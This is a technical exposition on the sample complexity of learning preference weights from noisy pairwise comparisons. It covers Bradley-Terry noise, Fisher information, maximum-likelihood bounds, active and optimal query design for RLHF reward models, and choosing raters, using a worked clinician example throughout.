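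Being confident in the result costs some further answers. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower bound on the average number of answers, which for a small failure probability δ and a large n is close to

log₂ n / (1 − H(η)) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2η) log₂((1 − η)/η)).

Gretta and Price report that algorithms can match this bound. For the clinician, a target of 0.05 radians divides the 90° range into about 16 positions. At η = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 11 answers, compared with four when she makes no mistakes. A target ten times smaller takes about 17 answers, compared with eight without mistakes. These counts are rough because n is small. Convergence is still geometric when answers are noisy.

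The same holds with more features, because attribute-wise binary search bisects each axis separately. For six features and an error of 0.05, it needs 35 answers without noise, about 90 at η = 0.1 and about 430 at η = 0.3.

### When near ties become coin flips

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people answer near ties least accurately, and bisection converges on near ties. When the feature difference has length 1, a question s radians from the clinician's true angle has a score gap of about s, and she answers it correctly with a probability of about 1/2 + βs/4. With unit-length weights, her sensitivity is β = 7.6, so she is right 59% of the time at 0.05 radians and 51% at 0.005 radians.

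The number of tosses needed to tell a slightly biased coin from a fair one is proportional to one over the bias squared. Each time s halves, the bias halves too, so each step of the bisection takes four times as many answers as the one before. The last step accounts for most of the total, which therefore grows as 1/ε². If answers flip with constant probability, every halving takes the same number of answers, and the total is that number times the number of halvings.

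Gretta and Price study a more general version of this problem, which Karp and Kleinberg introduced. It assumes only that the chance of one answer rises steadily along the line. The aim is to find a question for which that chance is within h of 1/2, much as toxicologists look for the dose that kills half of a population. This takes on the order of log(n)/h² answers. For Bradley-Terry answers, h is about βε/4, so the number of answers again grows as 1/ε².

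One alternative is to ask each question many times and follow the majority answer. In theory, this requires more queries, by a factor that grows with log log n, where n is the number of positions. Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms avoid this factor, but Gretta and Price estimate that the better one would use fewer queries than repetition only when n exceeds 10 to the power of 10¹¹. In a test with a billion positions, repetition used 2.3 times as many queries as Gretta and Price's algorithm.

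### The information in one comparison

Fisher information gives the 1/ε² rate with its constant. It measures how sharply the probability of an answer changes with the weights. Let x be the difference between the features of A and B, let p be the probability that the person prefers A, and let y be 1 if they choose A and 0 if they choose B. Under Bradley-Terry, the derivative of the answer's log-probability with respect to w is β(y − p)x. It averages zero, and since y has variance p(1 − p), its covariance matrix is

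I(w) = β² p(1 − p) xxᵀ.

This matrix is the Fisher information of one answer. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the options tie, and it approaches zero as the answer becomes certain. The matrix xxᵀ means the answer is informative only along the direction of x.

The clinician example shows the effect of p. She picks A over B 92% of the time and C over D 40% of the time, but comparing C with D gives twice as much information about the direction of her weights.

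Information from independent answers adds up, and with enough answers the standard error in a given direction approaches one over the square root of the total. If x has length 1 and p is near 0.5, each answer contributes β²/4. A standard error of s therefore takes about

n = 4 / (β²s²)

answers. For s = 0.05 this is 1,600 answers at β = 1, 28 at the clinician's β = 7.6, and 4 at β = 20. People's sensitivity can thus account for a 400-fold difference between two query counts with the same target.

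The formula assumes that every question is already a near tie, so it doesn't count the answers needed to find such questions. At β = 20, a question 0.15 radians from the true angle gets the same answer 95% of the time. Even a person who never errs needs four answers to reach this target by bisection, so a count of 4 from the formula mainly indicates that noise is no longer the biggest obstacle. The formula assumes that β is known, but near ties give no information about β because x is then at right angles to w. It also assumes that the model is correct and that answers are independent. If a person remembers their last answer and repeats it, the repeat adds no information.

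A margin of one standard error on each side also covers only about two thirds of cases. Reaching 95% confidence requires 3.84 times as many answers, assuming the errors are roughly normal, an approximation that holds only with many answers. Zhao and Jun use a 2021 theorem that does not need this approximation. For one near-tied question asked repeatedly, at 95% confidence, the theorem applies only after about 1,500 answers, whatever the value of β. Its interval then extends 5.3 standard errors on each side, compared with the usual two.

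The table gives the number of answers needed to bring the clinician's direction within each target at 95% confidence. The Bradley-Terry row uses the normal approximation and assumes near ties from the start.

| Model of error | 0.05 radians | 0.005 radians |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 4 | 8 |
| Constant flip, η = 0.1 | 11 | 17 |
| Constant flip, η = 0.3 | 51 | 79 |
| Bradley-Terry, β = 7.6 | 106 | 10,600 |
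| Bounded error, τ = 0.079 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

At the looser target, the Bradley-Terry clinician needs about twice as many answers as someone who gets 30% of all questions wrong, and at the stricter target she needs over 130 times as many. The bounded-error row has no numbers because an adversary may answer every question whose gap is below τ as if the clinician's angle were up to 0.079 radians from its true value, so no number of answers can guarantee an error smaller than 0.079 radians.

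The number of answers needed also rises with the number of features. Unit-length weights with d features can vary in d − 1 directions. The answers are divided among these directions, and the errors in all of them add up. If near-tied questions cover the directions evenly, reaching a root-mean-square weight error of ε takes about 4(d − 1)²/(β²ε²) answers. For six features and ε = 0.05, this is 40,000 answers at β = 1, about 690 at β = 7.6 and 100 at β = 20.

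By the same formula, the 40 or so comparisons per person in the transplant study would give an error of 0.05 only if β were about 32. At β = 7.6, the error would be about 0.2. The estimate is crude for so few answers, and it ignores the information from the "too close to call" button and the rule that weights cannot be negative. Still, it suggests that a person's judgement must be very steady for 40 comparisons to determine six weights precisely.

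### Noisy ratings

Once ratings are noisy, the number needed also grows as 1/s², where s is the target standard error. If a person's rating equals the true score plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, one rating of an outcome with features φ carries information φφᵀ/σ². When φ has length 1 and points along the direction of interest, reaching a standard error of s in that direction takes σ²/s² ratings. With s = 0.05, this is 4 ratings at σ = 0.1 and 100 at σ = 0.5.

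A near-tied comparison therefore gives as much information as a rating with σ = 2/β, or 0.26 for the clinician. If she can rate programmes more accurately than that on the same scale, ratings are the better choice. Ratings also don't depend on finding near ties, since a rating is equally informative whether the programme is excellent or mediocre.

The slow rate comes from noisy judgement and very little from limiting the clinician to a yes-or-no answer. If she could report the score gap she perceives as a number, with logistic noise included, each report would provide information β²/3. When the programmes nearly tie, her yes-or-no preference provides β²/4, three quarters as much.

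### Maximum likelihood from existing comparisons

The standard way to fit a Bradley-Terry model to existing data is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound its error for linear rewards. They set β = 1, so a steadier person has longer weights. If the n compared pairs cover every direction in which the weights can vary, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

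‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where C is an unspecified constant. Reducing the error by half takes four times as many comparisons, as with Fisher information.

The error on the left is measured in a covariance-weighted norm, ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv), where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the compared pairs. This norm is the root-mean-square of v·x over those pairs, so the theorem bounds the typical error in the predicted score gap on pairs like those people compared. Dividing the bound by the square root of Σ's smallest eigenvalue gives a bound on the ordinary distance between weight vectors. If the programmes in the data differ a tenth as much in access as in life-years, and the two differences are uncorrelated, the theorem allows ten times as much error in the access weight as in the life-years weight. If the programmes never differ in access, the comparisons put no limit on the access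 weight.

The quantity γ depends on the range of rewards. If no feature vector is longer than L and no weight vector is longer than B, then

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)),

which is the value of p(1 − p) at a score gap of LB. The required number of comparisons is proportional to 1/γ². This factor is 26 at LB = 1, about 23,000 at LB = 5 and nearly 500 million at LB = 10.

The bound is therefore far worse for people with steady judgement, even though the Fisher formula gives them the lowest counts. The proof allows every comparison to be as lopsided as the range permits, while the Fisher formula assumes near ties. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) shows that much of the bound's dependence on the range comes from the proof technique. It considers items that each have their own score, and the range of scores grows with the number of items, d, as it would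 if the scores were normally distributed. An earlier bound requires the number of comparisons per pair to grow faster than exp(8√log d) log d. Working directly with the Fisher information matrix lowers this to (log d)^2.5. For 100 items, ignoring constants, the two expressions are about 130 million and 46.

Other papers avoid the problem by assuming a narrow range of rewards. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) takes all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which keeps p(1 − p) above 0.18 and reduces the effect of the range to a small constant. With β = 1, however, this assumption also implies a very unreliable judge, who prefers the best possible outcome to the worst only 73% of the time.

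Accurate gaps on the compared pairs don't guarantee good choices. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four actions where the action that scores best under the maximum-likelihood weights has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. They fix this with a pessimistic rule, which scores each policy by its lowest value under any weights that are still plausible. The rule penalises actions that the data barely cover, and its loss in their example shrinks as 1/√n. It would also have lowered the score of the drastic reform in the earlier example, because the reform's features lay far outside the range of every question.

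### Learning from people's mistakes

Noise can make some questions more informative. In Ge and colleagues' example, one option in every pair is better on every feature, so error-free answers reveal nothing about the weights. If answers follow the Bradley-Terry model instead, how often people pick the worse option can reveal the weights.

The clinician with β = 10 on the sum-to-one scale prefers a programme 80% of the time if it is ahead by 0.2 on life-years and equal on access, and 65% of the time if it is ahead by 0.2 on access and equal on life-years. The log-odds of these percentages are 1.4 and 0.6, which are in the same 7 to 3 ratio as her weights.

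This only works if the noise model is right. If her mistakes were slips of the finger, she would make them equally often in both comparisons, and the same calculation would give the two features equal weight. A designer who fits Bradley-Terry weights to lopsided comparisons is relying on the exact frequency of rare mistakes. For a related reason, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing outcomes with fairly similar rewards. The log-odds diverge as a probability approaches 0 or 1. At β = 10, a preference of 99% implies a reward gap of 0.46 and a preference of 99.9% implies 0.69, but it takes hundreds of answers to tell the two percentages apart.

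### An impossibility theorem and its worst case

Ge and colleagues also prove that no algorithm learning from passive data can guarantee a share of mispredicted pairs of at most ε for every distribution of pairs, using a number of comparisons polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/δ. This holds when the chance of a wrong answer rises continuously to 1/2 as the gap closes, as it does under both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller.

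The proof fixes ε, then picks two outcomes so close that people order them correctly with probability at most 1/2 + exp(−1/ε). Every comparison in the data, and every comparison to be predicted, is between these two outcomes, so the model's predictions are either all correct or all wrong. Learning the correct order takes at least on the order of exp(1/ε) answers, which is about 490 million for ε = 0.05.

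The theorem is correct, but it relies heavily on this worst case. For the clinician to be that unsure, the two programmes' scores would have to differ by less than a billionth. The exponential growth in 1/ε comes from the choice of pair, since a closer pair would require more answers. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every distribution of pairs, but it does not show that the number of answers needed grows exponentially for any fixed population of pairs.

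With evenly spread pairs, for example, the number of comparisons needed is large but not exponential in 1/ε. For six features, β = 1 and a target of ε = 1.6% mispredicted pairs (a weight error of 0.05), exp(1/ε) is about 10²⁷, whereas Fisher information gives about 50,000 comparisons. Near-tied questions need 40,000 for the same weight error, so choosing questions carefully saves little when a person is this noisy.

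The worst case also depends on the measure of accuracy. A model that puts Ge and colleagues' pair in the wrong order is counted as completely wrong, although the mistake loses less than a billionth of a point. Alovisetti and colleagues use a looser measure, which excludes mistakes that lose less than ε, and the number of evaluations needed is then not exponential. In their setting, a person repeatedly ranks a fixed list of k items, with noise of variance at most V in each score. They prove that the number of rankings must grow as V/ε², and their algorithm achieves this up to a logarithmic factor. The noise that produces Bradley-Terry comparisons has V = 1.64/β², so the number again grows as 1/(β²ε²).

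If people name only their favourite item, the number of evaluations needed must also be divided by the chance that they pick the least popular item. If people pick that item 1% of the time, the learner needs about 100 times as many evaluations, because it rarely gets information about that item.

Ge and colleagues show that an existing algorithm needs a number of comparisons that is polynomial in d and 1/ε if the pairs meet two conditions. The main condition, Tsybakov noise, limits the share of very hard questions: for some constants A and α, at most a fraction A·t^(α/(1−α)) of the pairs may have an error probability within t of 1/2. The pairs must also be "well-behaved", meaning that the feature differences have no large gaps or spikes near zero in any direction and extreme values are rare. Bradley-Terry answers about evenly spread pairs satisfy the Tsybakov condition with α = 1/2, since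 the share of pairs with an error probability within t of 1/2 is then proportional to t. The exponent in the polynomial is of order 1/α with an unspecified constant, so the theorem gives no usable number of questions.

### Asking each question repeatedly

Ge and colleagues can estimate the weights themselves from noisy answers by using adaptive questions. They run a binary search attribute by attribute, asking each question T times and following the majority answer. If the vote is too close, they infer that the true weights lie near the plane being tested and move on to the next axis.

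The number of repeats, T, depends on how accurately a person answers when the score gap is about as small as the target allows. This accuracy is p₀ = F(ε/√(d − 1)), where F(g) is the chance of a correct answer at a score gap of g. T must be proportional to 1/(p₀ − 1/2)², times a logarithmic term for confidence. In the constant-flip model, p₀ does not depend on ε, so the total stays logarithmic apart from a small correction. Under Bradley-Terry, p₀ approaches 1/2 as ε shrinks, so T grows.

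Ge and colleagues state that for logistic noise the total grows only as √d/ε, and conclude that adaptive querying has a much better bound than passive data. This rate does not follow from their theorem. With β = 1, p₀ − 1/2 is about ε/(4√(d − 1)), so the theorem's formula gives about 16(d − 1)/ε² repeats of each question, before logarithmic factors. For six features and an error of 0.05, that is 32,000 repeats, or about 800,000 with the constants in the proof.

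Adaptive querying therefore still has the 1/ε² rate. Its advantage is that it can query every direction, whereas a fixed data set may leave out a trade-off. The repeated questions are specific to this algorithm. Maximum likelihood can combine answers to different questions, so nobody has to answer the same one thousands of times.

### Margin and connectivity

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) distinguishes two properties that determine how well a fitted model orders new pairs. The margin of a pair is its true score gap. A model orders the pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the margin.

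Connectivity describes how well the compared pairs cover the outcomes on which the model will be used. It is the smallest value, over any two candidate models, of their mean squared disagreement about score gaps on the compared pairs divided by the variance of their difference over the test outcomes. It is low when two models agree on almost all the compared pairs but disagree about the test outcomes. For a linear reward, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. This eigenvalue converts Zhu and colleagues' norm into a distance between weights.

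These two properties give a lower bound on accuracy. For any threshold k, the share of correctly ordered pairs is at least

(share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity),

where D is a constant. The complexity term grows with the flexibility of the model class and shrinks with the number of comparisons. The subtracted part limits the share of pairs whose gap error could exceed k. The best k depends on the data: a low threshold includes more pairs but demands more precise gaps.

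The bound also covers neural networks, but this generality makes it looser. Its complexity term, which bounds the squared error, shrinks as 1/√n at best. Halving the error in the gaps could therefore require 16 times as many comparisons, rather than the four times as many required under Zhu and colleagues' bound for linear rewards.

The benefit of large margins is compatible with the finding that near ties are the most informative questions, because margin matters for the pairs that the model has to order, while Fisher information concerns the pairs that people answer. A few precise answers about near ties can determine the weights well enough to order thousands of pairs with large gaps. Increasing β helps with both, since it makes answers near a tie more reliable and enlarges every gap relative to the noise. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues multiplied all the rewards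 by a factor that plays the same role as β. When the factor was small, improving connectivity did not help.

They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets, using fixed features from a language model, and tested all four models on UltraFeedback, one of those sets. A separate reward model supplied the test labels. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82% accuracy. Training on SHP, which had the highest connectivity to the test set but the smallest margins, gave 78%. The two safety-focused data sets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had larger margins than SHP but much lower connectivity, and gave 74% and 75%. The pattern fits the theory, but four data sets are a small test, and HH-RLHF did no better than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having nearly four times the connectivity and a slightly larger margin.

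Designers often build preference data sets by generating N responses to a prompt and pairing the best with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger N widens the margins but lowers the connectivity, because the winners all come from the top of the range, which leaves few comparisons between middling responses. They recommend a large N when preference labels are scarce and a small N when labels are plentiful.

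## Mathematical results on choosing the next question

No method of choosing questions improves on the 1/ε² rate for Bradley-Terry answers, but a good one reduces the constant factor. It can also avoid asking thousands of questions about trade-offs that are already well estimated while leaving another untested.

### Volume removal and information gain

Volume removal is the simplest selection rule. If answers are always correct, it picks the question that splits the feasible set most evenly, as bisection does. If answers are noisy, the learner keeps a probability for each candidate w, and the answer "A" removes a share 1 − P(A | w) of that probability. Each question's score is the total probability removed by whichever of its two possible answers removes less, and the rule picks the question with the highest score. The score can be at most one half.

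This rule can score a useless question as highly as an informative one. Suppose every w₁ from 0 to 1 is equally likely and answers follow Bradley-Terry with β = 10. Comparing A = (0.8, 0.2) with B = (0.2, 0.8) removes half of the probability whichever programme the clinician picks. Comparing A with itself also removes half, because each answer has probability 1/2 under every candidate w, but the answer gives the learner no information about w.

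Information gain corrects this by subtracting the person's uncertainty from the learner's:

gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p(w)).

Here p(w) is the chance of the answer "A" under w, p̄ is its average over all candidates, and H is the binary entropy. For A against B, the learner's uncertainty about the answer is one bit. Knowing the person's weights would still leave 0.39 bits on average, so the gain is 0.61 bits. For A against itself, both terms equal one bit and the gain is zero. Comparing (0.55, 0.45) with (0.45, 0.55) offers the same one-for-one trade-off as A against B on a smaller scale, but gains only 0.06 bits because people with almost any weights would find the two options hard to choose between.

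A good question is therefore one that the learner can't predict but the person can answer with confidence.

### Near ties and clear differences

That is consistent with the earlier finding that Fisher information is highest at a tie, because the finding holds only among feature differences of the same length. Two programmes can tie because they are almost identical or because large differences between them cancel out, and only the second kind of tie is informative.

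When a question trades life-years for access one for one, the feature difference is (s, −s). The log-odds of the clinician's answer are 4s, and the information is proportional to s²p(1 − p). The information is low for small s, because the programmes hardly differ, and low for large s, because she nearly always gives the same answer. It peaks at log-odds of 2.4, where she picks the better programme 92% of the time. The question A against B, with s = 0.6, is at this peak and provides 11 times as much information as (0.55, 0.45) against (0.45, 0.55), and 1.6 times as much as (1, 0) against (0, 1).

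The best question is a near tie between two very different programmes. If the designer can't build one, a comparison that the clinician answers the same way nine times out of ten is far better than one between near-identical programmes. This advice depends on the Bradley-Terry model. If she instead made mistakes at a constant rate, all these one-for-one trades would be equally informative.

### Shrinking the confidence ellipsoid

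After many answers, the plausible weight vectors roughly fill an ellipsoid around the estimate, which is narrow in the directions that the questions have tested. D-optimal design makes its volume as small as possible by maximising the determinant of the total Fisher information. If H is the information collected so far, a question with feature difference z multiplies the determinant by

1 + β²p(1 − p) zᵀH⁻¹z.

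The term zᵀH⁻¹z is the variance of the predicted score gap. Once the estimate is fairly precise, half the logarithm of the whole factor approximates the information gain, so the two rules pick nearly the same questions.

With three features, for example, unit-length weights can vary in two directions. Suppose the standard errors are 0.1 in one direction and 0.2 in the other, which corresponds to information of 100 and 25. At β = 7.6, a near-tied question adds about 14 to the information in the direction it tests. This shrinks the ellipse's area by 20% if the question tests the direction with the larger error, but by only 6% if it tests the other.

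G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance among pairs in the pool. In this example it also tests the less certain direction, reducing the larger standard error from 0.2 to 0.16. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two designs are the same when all answers are equally noisy.

Under Bradley-Terry, D-optimal and G-optimal designs can differ. Suppose a pool contains only two comparisons, and the learner doesn't know whether the clinician prefers more or less of each feature. In the life-years pair, one programme is ahead by 0.3 on life-years and level on access, and she prefers it 89% of the time. In the access pair, one programme is ahead by 0.1 on access and level on life-years, and she prefers it 57% of the time. D-optimal design divides the answers equally between the pairs. G-optimal design gives 72% of them to the life-years pair, even though its order is already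 obvious, because lopsided answers make the exact size of a gap hard to estimate.

### Guarantees for any pool

Designers often have to choose all the comparisons before anybody answers. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee for this case in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They use an optimal design to pick T pairs for labelling from a large pool of prompts and language-model responses. They measure accuracy by the loss on the worst prompt when the model picks the response with the highest estimated reward.

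This loss is at most the product of two factors. The first is the error in the weights, measured relative to how well the questions cover each direction, which is of order √d. The second is the largest standard error of a predicted gap, which the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem limits to about √(d/T). The loss therefore shrinks as d/√T, up to logarithmic factors. Scheid and colleagues also prove that no method can beat this rate on every pool if d is at least 16 and T is at least d².

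The two bounds have the same rate but differ greatly in size. With 16 features, the upper bound guarantees an expected loss of 0.05 only after about 2.5 billion comparisons, whereas the lower bound would allow it after 256. The result shows how the count scales with d and T, but a designer can't use it to decide how many labels to buy.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this design leaves out the factor p(1 − p) and so may not be optimal for Bradley-Terry answers. The effect is small under the assumptions of Scheid and colleagues. The weights and features have length at most 1, so p(1 − p) stays between 0.105 and 0.25, and ignoring it raises the worst prediction variance by a factor of at most 2.4. This increase could be much larger with more consistent raters.

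Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) present an adaptive method in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. It refits the weights after every answer and then selects the pair whose predicted gap has the highest variance, which is G-optimal design one question at a time. They prove that after T answers the loss on the worst prompt is of order d√(κ/T), where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). So the number of answers needed for a given loss is proportional to κ, which is about 10 if log-odds stay below 2 and about 22,000 if they can reach 10.

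Das and colleagues also show that choosing prompts at random can leave a large error. In their example, all but one of N prompts test the same trade-off, and the remaining prompt tests a different one. With N = 10,000 and 500 random questions, there is at least a 90% chance that the learner never sees that prompt, receives answers that all agree, and gets that prompt wrong. The loss on that prompt is then 9.2 in log-odds.

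The result depends heavily on the measure of accuracy, since the loss averaged over all 10,000 prompts is less than 0.001. The example also works only when there are far fewer questions than prompts, so it doesn't prove that random sampling would keep failing on a fixed pool as the budget grew. A learner could find the odd prompt from its features alone. The advantage over random sampling here comes from covering every trade-off, which a design fixed in advance can do just as well.

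Scheid and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee that the loss shrinks to zero when an adversary supplies the prompts one at a time. The method cannot ensure that it covers every trade-off, because one may appear too late to test.

### Dividing uncertainty by distance from a tie

Zhao and Jun want the model to order every pair in the pool correctly. They argue that the width of a confidence interval is the wrong thing to minimise for this goal. An interval from 0.5 to 3.5 for the log-odds is enough to tell which response is better because it excludes zero, whereas a narrower interval from −0.5 to 1.1 includes zero and leaves the order undecided.

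Write θ = βw, so that z·θ is the log-odds of an answer. Zhao and Jun divide each pair's standard error by |z·θ|, its distance from a tie, and choose the shares λ of answers that make the worst ratio as small as possible. Its square is their measure of difficulty:

ρ* = min over λ of max over z of zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (z·θ)².

H(λ) is the average Fisher information per answer when λ sets each pair's share of the answers. The number of answers needed is roughly ρ* times a logarithmic term that depends on the required confidence.

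In the pool of two comparisons, this objective allocates only 5% of the answers to the life-years pair. The last column below shows how many answers are needed for both estimated log-odds to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero.

| Objective | Life-years pair | Access pair | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 50% | 50% | 350 |
| G-optimal | 72% | 28% | 610 |
| Uncertainty divided by distance from a tie | 5% | 95% | 180 |

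Computing the ideal shares requires the true weights, which the learner is trying to find. Zhao and Jun's algorithm approximates them in rounds:

1. Collect warm-up answers with a G-optimal design and fit a rough estimate.
2. Use the estimate to allocate questions, and collect enough answers to bring the error for every undecided pair below a target.
3. Remove the pairs whose estimated log-odds are further from zero than the target.
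4. Halve the target and repeat until no pair remains.
5. Ask all the questions from the rounds again, and fit the final weights to the new answers only.

If the smallest log-odds in the pool are 0.05, this takes about seven rounds. Clear pairs drop out early, so the later rounds can consist mostly of near ties.

The guarantee also includes terms that do not depend on how the pairs are spread around a tie. The number of warm-up answers grows as d²/κ₀, where κ₀ is the smallest p(1 − p) in the pool, a value the learner must know in advance. For six features, 100 pairs and 95% confidence, the warm-up formula gives about a million answers. In their simulations, Zhao and Jun replace it with 5d answers, which would be 30 for six features. The theorem identifies which near ties are worth labelling, but it does not show that a small number of answers is enough.

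### The lower bound and very clear preferences

To show that ρ* is a real measure of difficulty, Zhao and Jun prove a lower bound for every method that orders all pairs correctly with probability 1 − δ. They look for the smallest change to the weights that would reverse at least one pair. If the original and altered weights predict almost the same answers, no method can tell them apart without asking many questions. When no log-odds in the pool exceed B in size, the average number of answers must be at least

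8κ_B ρ* log(1/(2.4δ)),

where κ_B is the value of p(1 − p) at log-odds of B. In the pool of two comparisons, B is 2.1 and ρ* is 48, so any method with 95% confidence needs at least 79 answers on average. The rough count of 180 for the ideal allocation is reasonably close.

The condition on B matters because the factor 8κ_B falls from 1.6 at B = 1 to 0.0004 at B = 10, where the lower bound is almost uninformative. The bound weakens because ρ* overstates the difficulty of very clear preferences. At log-odds of 10, the clinician would give the wrong answer about once in 22,000 questions, so a few answers would settle the order. But the Fisher information is so low that the pair contributes as much to ρ* as one that she answers 53% to 47%, and an allocation based on ρ* would assign many questions to both. The objective is therefore near-optimal for pools of moderately difficult pairs, but can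 waste questions when some pairs are extremely one-sided.

### A greedy rule

Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm skips the rounds and doesn't need κ₀. For each pair, it computes the half-width of the confidence interval minus the distance of the estimate from zero:

D(z) − |z·θ̂|.

This is how much the interval's half-width must shrink before the interval excludes a tie. The algorithm selects the pair with the largest value for the next question. Of the intervals above, the wide one has a half-width of 1.5 around an estimate of 2, which gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The narrow one has a half-width of 0.8 around an estimate of 0.3, which gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The greedy rule therefore picks the narrow one, while the rule of Das and colleagues would pick the wide one.

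The advantage is clearest when each pair tests a separate weight. Zhao and Jun consider d such pairs, where one hard pair has small log-odds ε and the rest have log-odds of 1. Here ε measures the distance from a tie, not the error in the weights. The number of answers needed to settle a pair is inversely proportional to the square of its log-odds, so the hard pair needs about 1/ε² answers and each easy pair needs a constant number. Choosing by variance alone samples all the pairs at similar rates until the hard one is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² answers in total. The greedy rule stops sampling easy pairs once their intervals exclude zero, which reduces the total to order d + 1/ε².

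With six pairs and ε = 0.05, reaching 1.96 standard errors on every pair takes about 45,000 answers under the variance rule and about 6,200 under the greedy rule. Nearly all of the 6,200 go to the hard pair. The saving cannot be much larger than a factor of d. If all six pairs were equally close to a tie, the two rules would take about the same number of answers.

### Why ask the same questions twice?

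The last step of Zhao and Jun's main algorithm asks the questions from its earlier rounds again, which doubles the number of answers collected. They include this step because their confidence bound requires a fixed set of questions, chosen without regard to the answers used in the fit. Choosing questions based on earlier answers can bias a simple average. For example, if somebody tosses a fair coin once, and tosses it again only after tails, the average share of heads is 62.5%. Repeating the questions removes the problem if the new answers are independent of the old ones, so the repeats should go to somebody else with the same preferences.

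Zhao and Jun mistakenly cite a 2011 result by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári when they say that many similar bounds have the same requirement. That result is a self-normalised bound, which measures error relative to the information collected so far and allows each question to depend on all earlier answers. Das and colleagues prove a self-normalised bound for Bradley-Terry comparisons, and Liu and colleagues prove another for their own adaptive method. A learner can therefore keep the answers to questions it chose adaptively and still have a valid guarantee.

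The price is a wider interval. Zhao and Jun's bound covers one predicted gap at a time, and its width contains no factor of √d. The bound of Das and colleagues covers every direction at once, and its width grows as the square root of

d log(St/d) + log(t/δ),

where t is the number of answers and S limits the length of θ. The number of answers needed for a given width grows with the square of that width, so it can rise by a factor of about d.

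For six features, 1,000 answers, S = 1 and a pool of 100 pairs, the adaptive bound requires about three times as many answers as the fixed-design bound if their constants are equal. With 1,000 features and 100,000 answers, the ratio is about 360. Asking every question twice doubles the number of answers. The adaptive bound is valid without repeated questions, but repeating them can give a proof with fewer answers, especially for language-model features. The greedy rule uses the fixed-design interval without repeating its questions, so outside special cases its intervals are only a heuristic.

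### Comparing neighbours in a reward table

In the tabular setting of Drago and colleagues, each question compares two trajectories that differ in one state-action pair. Every feature difference therefore has the same length, and the best questions are those closest to a tie.

With 20 state-action pairs in a stage, 19 comparisons can link them all, and the gaps along the links give every reward up to a shared constant. Drago and colleagues call a smallest sufficient set of comparisons a query basis. Its index V is the lowest value of p(1 − p) among them, so one lopsided comparison lowers the index of the whole set. They bound the number of answers needed for an error of ε by the order of

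S⁴A⁴H log(1/δ) / (ε²V²),

provided that the rewards are not too large. In this formula, S and A count states and actions, and H counts stages.

The best basis comes from sorting the state-action pairs by reward and comparing each with the next. If four pairs have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in log-odds units, comparing neighbours gives gaps of 1 and an index of 0.197. Linking 0 to 3, 3 to 1 and 1 to 2 instead creates a gap of 3, which lowers the index to 0.045 and makes the bound on the number of answers 19 times as high.

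The learner doesn't know the order in advance, so Drago and colleagues' algorithm begins by asking about every pair in turn (190 per stage for 20 state-action pairs). It keeps a confidence interval for each value of p(1 − p), and drops a comparison when an optimistic estimate of the best basis containing it is still worse than a pessimistic estimate of the best basis overall. Finding the exact best basis can take an unlimited number of answers if another is almost as good. The algorithm therefore accepts an index within a chosen factor of the best one, so the search need not change the order of the total number of answers.

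That total is still high. With 5 states, 4 actions and 10 stages, S⁴A⁴H is 1.6 million before dividing by ε²V², compared with a minimum of about 860 error-free comparisons. Errors can accumulate because the rewards at the two ends of a chain are linked only through the sum of the estimated gaps between them. Drago and colleagues find it counterintuitive that mild preferences are more useful than strong ones, and suggest that this may be a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model. Their doubt is reasonable, because the advantage depends on people reporting mild preferences at exactly the frequencies the model predicts.

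### Choosing who answers

When several people are available, the learner can choose the rater as well as the question. Liu and colleagues give each rater a sensitivity β that may vary by subject, so a lawyer can be more consistent on legal questions than on music. Their algorithm compares every combination of question and rater and picks the one that most increases the determinant of the Fisher information.

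The most consistent rater is provably not always the most informative. The rater affects the Fisher information of one answer only through the multiplier β²p(1 − p), which the table gives for three raters who share the clinician's weights.

| Sensitivity β | A against B (gap 0.24) | C against D (gap 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 24 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 160 |

The rater with β = 30 almost never picks B over A, so makes too few mistakes to reveal the size of the gap. On the near tie, the steadiest rater is by far the best. If the designer can create near ties at will, the steadiest rater is always the best for learning the direction of the weights.

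As the number of answers grows, the joint method reaches the D-optimal design, and its determinant is at least as high as from choosing only the questions or only the raters. If the policy follows the pessimistic rule of Zhu and colleagues, the loss from acting on the model shrinks as 1/√T. These theorems assume each rater's sensitivity is known. In practice, Liu and colleagues estimate it from past answers, and a wrong estimate would distort both the choice of rater and the fitted weights.

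Liu and colleagues conclude that legal questions should not go only to lawyers, because people from other fields can offer valuable insights. Their theorem gives little support for this, because all the raters in it have the same weights. A less steady rater therefore contributes useful mistakes rather than a different point of view.

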